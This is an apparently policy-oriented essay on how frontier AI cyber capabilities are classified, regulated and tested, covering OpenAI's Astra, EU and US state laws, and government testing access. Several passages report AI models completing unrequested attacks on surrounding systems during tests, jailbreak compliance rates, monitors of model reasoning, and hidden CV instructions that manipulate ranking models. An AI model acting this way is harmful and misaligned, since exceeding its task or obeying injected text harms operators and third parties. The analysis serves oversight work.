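Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs safeguards before the company deploys it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. In August, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached that level.

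OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a well-defended operating system.

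This is strong evidence of skill, but the published examples cover a browser and an operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI does not explain how it got from two examples to "many". Its verdict is still credible because the classification went against the company's interests.

The classification came with restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, and a programme for defenders was to follow. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more often, and it refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one in twelve, so OpenAI added filters and watched high-risk accounts more closely. Automatic monitors now check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports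 that these checks may interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this caution to both the early evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, so it is impossible to tell how much the classification threshold would have achieved alone.

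OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing the classification. Its framework allows a release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the company judged that they had. It based this case partly on a test in which Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. In AISI's simulations later that month, Astra completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs. The two tests put the model in different situations, but anyone deciding from the first alone would have thought Astra much safer.

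A developer can also change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time. The new version may well be stricter. But Anthropic's 2025 policy listed serious cyberattacks as a danger that still needed a threshold, and the 2026 version dropped the category without setting one.

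Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum, under which a model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete The Last Ones at all with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. The rule would apply only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. This condition is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, but it fails to, because the statistical method they chose puts the lower end above zero after a single success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues rightly want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, since a developer could otherwise avoid the threshold by testing less.

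### Security duties in EU law

The EU AI Act sets separate security duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It also lists threats that providers must guard against, including poisoned data, inputs designed to mislead the model, and breaches of confidentiality.

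This duty depends on what the system is used for, so a tool that ranks job applicants will have to meet it from December 2027, even if its model is too weak to help any hacker. The legislators' reasoning is that an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV and move to the top of the list, which would be unfair to everyone else.

Since nobody can make a model immune to manipulation, a strict reading of Article 15 might rule out many systems. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's scientific service, said that a provider may comply by reducing the risk elsewhere in the system, for example by removing hidden text from CVs before the model reads them. It warned that this would not always be possible, and that some high-risk systems built on new AI techniques might be unable to comply.

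Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever people use them for. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles. The wording itself creates one difficulty, because a company cannot tell from "appropriate" or "adequate" whether it has done enough.

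The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes the second duty more specific. A company that signs must write a safety and security framework. It has to define its own risk tiers, justify them, describe the protection each tier would require, and estimate when its models will reach the next one. Before it puts a model on the market, it must:

- identify the systemic risks and develop scenarios for them;
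- analyse each risk, including through tests of the model;
- decide whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria;
- add protection and repeat the process if they are not.

A signatory must name the attackers it intends to keep out and take security measures good enough to stop them. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes this commitment, which covers unauthorised release and access as well as theft. Naming the attackers makes it easier to check whether the measures are adequate. If a company names criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, a regulator can compare its measures with RAND's SL3 and ask why it left out foreign intelligence services. METR has drafted frameworks for an imaginary developer, including its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code. One of these frameworks sets SL3 as the minimum.

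Under the Code, as under OpenAI's policy, the company writes the tiers, but the Code also lets the EU AI Office examine them. The Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days, and the company must review the framework at least once a year. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it for failing to do so.

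### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three require developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. The California and New York laws concern catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

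Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the laws differ mainly in how anyone would find out if a company broke its promises.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates |

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a large developer's framework to cover cybersecurity and the risks from using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The attack on Hugging Face shows why internal use matters, since it began in a test, before any release. A developer that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It could still weaken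 a threshold, but it would have to disclose any significant change.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety practices to proving that they work. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, and the company writes its own safety framework. A company may therefore pass the audit by following a lenient framework, even if that framework allows the release of a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

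California's law has a similar weakness. Anterola and colleagues note that it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a standard that applies to everyone. A cautious company that promises a lot and falls slightly short may therefore be in more legal trouble than a careless one that promises little. A common minimum would remove the incentive to promise little, but none of the three laws contains one based on measured ability.

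Private citizens have a small role in enforcement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out lawsuits by individuals. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

### How standards give the duties content

An inspector needs a more detailed list to check whether a company's security is "appropriate", and technical standards can supply one. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile helps managers set priorities by describing results an organisation should achieve, such as protecting its AI systems from attack. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which select measures from its general catalogue of security controls and adapt them to particular kinds of AI system, such as agents. These overlays give engineers and auditors specific measures to look for.

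Britain has taken a similar approach with its voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which sets out baseline principles for organisations that develop or use AI. According to DSIT, the department for science and technology, the government consulted on the code in 2024 and planned from the start to turn it into a global standard. Sotiropoulos writes in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the planned result was a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards body. That specification has since led to a European standard, EN 304 223.

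The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* shows how a general duty becomes something an inspector can check. If an AI system will interact with other systems, the code requires its developers and operators to give it only the permissions it needs to function and to assess the risk of each. An inspector can list an agent's permissions and ask what each is for. If an agent that summarises emails can also delete them, the company has not followed the code. The code also requires companies to investigate outside suppliers before using them.

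Standards like these remain voluntary until a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. Under the EU AI Act, following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only if the EU has formally listed it for that purpose, so a European standard on AI security does not automatically qualify. A baseline standard suits a hospital or a bank better than a frontier developer. Limiting an agent's permissions and checking suppliers are worthwhile everywhere, but they will not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights.

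### Duties for models and duties for uses

Security evidence is good enough to justify some duties on frontier developers. If a model repeatedly takes over a simulated network, its developer should have to protect the weights, restrict the dangerous abilities and monitor for misuse, even if nobody can calculate the expected loss to within a factor of ten. Anterola and colleagues are uncertain about the cost of cybercrime, but their estimate for unrestricted access stays above $1 billion a year across the full range of that uncertainty. The exact figure matters more when deciding whether a particular restriction is sufficient, and there is still little evidence on that question.

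The law should specify the duty and leave the choice of test to a body that can change the test quickly. In April 2026, the test range The Last Ones distinguished the best models from the rest, but by December two models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range. A statute that named either range would soon apply the same label to models of very different ability. Developers also need to protect a model's weights before the test results arrive, since someone could steal them during evaluation. Training compute is known by then, so it is a reasonable trigger for that early protection.

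None of this evidence helps assess the risk of a harmful use that involves no attack. Suppose an insurer uses AI to assess 50,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 4% of them because the system treats certain postcodes as a sign of fraud. That is 2,000 people a year. The formula for risk still applies, with applications instead of attacks and wrongful refusals instead of break-ins, but a cyber test provides none of the numbers it needs.

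Thresholds designed for catastrophes would not cover this case either. The refusals are unlikely to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and the insurer may have bought a small model from a company with modest revenue. Lowering the thresholds would not help, because the harm depends on the insurer's data and decisions, which the model's developer may never see. Only a rule that applies to insurers' use of AI would require somebody to check for this harm.

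Expected loss is the wrong measure for some harms. The EU bans certain kinds of social scoring because it considers them incompatible with people's rights, not because it estimated the expected loss and found it too high. A version with a lower expected loss or better security would still be illegal.

Governments can connect the two sets of duties without merging them. The insurer needs to know how easily an applicant could manipulate the model it has bought, and the developer is best placed to test that. Requiring the developer to share the results would help the insurer secure its system, while the insurer would still be responsible for checking whom the system refuses.

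## Who may test AI models, and who sees the results

Duties based on a model's abilities work only if somebody can get access to the model, judge it without pressure and share the results. During 2026, the British institute temporarily lost access to some new American models. The American institute kept its access but lost two directors, and the White House told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

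### What developers agree to share

On 5 May 2026 the American institute, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on updated terms. NIST said the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

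Microsoft said it would build shared datasets and testing procedures with US government scientists, and that it had signed a similar agreement with UK AISI (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*). The American institute needs this help. It has far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the big technology companies, according to Jessica Ji of Georgetown University (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). But the help also makes the institute depend on the companies whose models it judges.

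No law requires developers to take part in testing. A company can withhold a model, hand it over too late for a thorough test, or change it afterward. It doesn't have to fix what the testers find, since NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary. Outsiders would struggle to notice any of this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements in May without explanation.

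Executive Order 14409 created a second route for testing AI models, through the NSA. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models", but he did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that the NSA also wants the models for its own work. That would give the agency a reason to finish testing them quickly.

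The NSA's programme leaves out models whose weights the developer publishes. White House officials told American companies this on 4 August, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Anyone can test such a model after its release, as the American and British institutes did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. But nobody can recall it by then, so the programme exempts the models that most need testing before release.

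### The block on the British institute

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI had not tested the model, and this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a Commons committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

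Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (25 September, republished by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president.

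An American official gave Politico two reasons: the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partner countries received the models, and the developers were American companies. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", but Bloomberg called it a change of policy. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that does not settle the disagreement, because American testers may have seen the model first.

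The first reason makes some sense. If a new model can find flaws in American government software, each additional copy or user adds a little to the risk that an enemy learns about those flaws. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and waiting leaves them less time to prepare. American developers also lose help in finding vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit UK AISI with finding several, and the American institute with none.

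The block lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that UK AISI had resumed testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine describes the block as covering every testing body outside the United States, but the request Politico reported concerned only the British one.

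When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The British institute has more money and staff than its American counterpart, but these don't give it a right to access the models.

### The halt to American publications

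On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told the American institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The institute could still test models and work with other agencies. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, the officials acted amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the institute was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may also have contributed to the pause.

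Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the institute publish again. He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. He also noted that the institute had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models in its public reports on DeepSeek. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a leading role in handling cyber threats, and he asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

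Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the institute had still not resumed publishing its research by 8 November. This is slightly too broad, because two joint publications have appeared since the June instruction. The assessment of Kimi K3 must have come after it, since the model was released in July, and NIST published the guidance on control incidents in October. Neither is an evaluation of an American model, which is what the halt appears to have stopped.

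The government was also still withholding its August testing framework from the public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The test results were not public at that point either.

### A flaw that nobody has repaired

An institute testing an unreleased model could realistically find that it can break into an email server used by thousands of hospitals and ministries, through a flaw the server's maker does not know about. Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview identified thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in April 2026.

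If the institute published everything at once, criminals could attack right away, while the hospitals waited for someone to write a fix. The institute also has reason to keep some of its methods private. Criminals could use its instructions to the model to draw out the same ability from another model, and developers could train future models on the test questions. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the company withholds the DualChem questions to prevent such training.

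Complete secrecy also fails, because the software's maker has to know about the flaw to repair it. If only the NSA has the result, outsiders cannot check that the agency told the maker. The NSA defends American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and an unrepaired flaw can be useful for spying. Outsiders, such as a hospital's security team, also could not catch mistakes in a classified test or allow for the conditions it was run under. When UK AISI published its Zero Energy results, it disclosed the router setting that had made the attack easier, so readers could discount the score.

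The institute could instead release the information in stages. It would tell the software's maker and the model's developer on the first day. Soon afterwards it would announce that a new model can break into widely used server software, without naming the product. The announcement would include how often the model succeeded and under what conditions. The institute would publish the details once most users had installed the fix.

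How long the details should stay secret depends on how fast organisations install repairs. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time the British government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If the institute published the details 14 days after the repair came out, an organisation that needs eight days to install it would be safe, but one that needs 50 would be exposed for 36 days. Rushing repairs is also risky. By November, repairs for flaws that AI had found had caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. An early general warning would give a hospital time to schedule staff and test the repair before installing it.

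An indefinite pause on publication also protects less each month. UK AISI estimates that leading open models trail the frontier by about 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, so criminals could have a model able to find the email flaw by some time between July and October, whether or not the institute had published anything.

The argument for secrecy is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Nobody can fix a weakness in every human body the way a company can patch its software, so the details of a dangerous biological method may never become harmless. The June instruction covered reports on both cyber and biological dangers, but the two need different rules.

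Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the classified reviews with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison works well for criteria and general results, but less well for technical details, because details of AI tests could help attackers in a way that published crash tests do not.

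### Who checks the NSA

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model, and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same agency sets the standard and verifies whether models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The NSA could also be tempted to set the threshold low, since Kosiba wants access to every model and the early-access scheme applies only to covered ones.

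The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research and development centres. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government under contract. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that may use a covered model early. No such criteria exist at present, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the government could use its influence over the choice of partners against companies it dislikes.

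The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money. It considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Finding the time may be harder, because the government has at most 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to trusted partners. A ten-day assessment would take a third of that period unless it ran alongside the NSA's own tests.

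The centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which pays for the centres, so an assessor that often contradicted the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. A second team of experts would still catch some honest mistakes, even if it were reluctant to challenge the NSA.

### A director for four days

The American institute's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST was still acting as director in November.

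That month two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more money and attention.

The institute would benefit from more influence. It appears to have tested the Claude models days before the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to them in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Most of the officials and business leaders who fought over the decision worked outside the institute. Independent findings are of limited use if decision-makers can ignore them, but an office that reports to those decision-makers may start adjusting its findings to please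 them.

The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the institute's role into law, raise its annual funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The act would make it harder for an administration to abolish the institute, but would not by itself stop one from dismissing its director or withholding a report. Congress would have to explicitly protect the director's job and the release of reports.

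### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and internal use, when incidents like the attack on Hugging Face can begin, and could read full records of what an agent did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press that testers who check only the final result can miss serious mistakes. For example, an agent asked to book a flight may book the right one but do something harmful in the process.

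However, the companies can limit these evaluators' access or end the arrangement. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing plays if companies also choose their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and enemy methods and give competing companies' models the same test. An evaluator inside one company may see much more of that company but be unable to compare it with its competitors.

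New York has tried to make its testers fully independent of AI companies. On 10 November it launched a programme in which more than 80 scientists, led from Binghamton University, will test advanced AI on the state's own computers. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, they can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they cannot test models before release, when a warning is most useful.

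| Tester | Sees unreleased models? | Who can end the access? | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|---|
| American institute | Yes, by agreement | The developer | Other agencies and the developer; evaluations of American models apparently not published since June 2026 |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | For up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | The developer | Classified, though the government may share them with developers and researchers |
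| UK AISI | Yes, again since October 2026 | The developer, and in practice Washington | Many published |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | The host company | Depends on their terms with the company |
| New York's programme | No | Nobody, for public models | State officials |

### Voluntary or mandatory tests

Cairncross argued in August for keeping the tests voluntary, saying a "regulatory regime" would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the June order "gets the balance right" and reports that technology companies had wanted to limit the government's early access to 14 days. Tom's Hardware mentions an early draft that would have made the process mandatory.

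An advantage of voluntary testing is that a willing developer may supply a model without its safeguards and explain how it works, while a developer compelled to take part may have its lawyers work out the least it must provide. But a company that expects bad results can stay away, and the public may never learn that it did. The government can then do little except improvise measures such as the Fable suspension.

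Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the June order a step in the right direction but wants the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Amodei has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models, so he also has a commercial reason to want the rule to cover open competitors. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead require frontier companies to hire licensed auditors, but not to follow their recommendations.

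Mandatory testing would need far more testers. The American institute completed about 40 evaluations between 2024 and May 2026, roughly two a month. If the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations grows as analysts expect, an average of nearly 60 new ones will appear each year between 2027 and 2030. Even if each needed only one test, the institute would have to work more than twice as fast. A developer whose product waited months for a test would have a fair complaint. The institute had about $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft would authorise $100 million.

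A government can require developers to submit a model for testing but let them release it whatever the results. Developers would have to give testers the model and enough time, and the testers would have to publish a summary. This would close the biggest gap in the voluntary system, developers' right to withhold a model from testers, without giving officials a veto they could use against a company they dislike. It would not stop a reckless developer from releasing a dangerous model. To prevent that, somebody needs the power to block a release, as the European Commission already has for the EU market, and courts need to be able to review the use of that power.

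Publishing test results matters even more if testing is compulsory, because a developer could not refuse to cooperate with an agency it considers unfair, as it could under a voluntary system. If the results were secret, neither the developer's competitors nor the public could tell whether the agency had treated two similar models alike.
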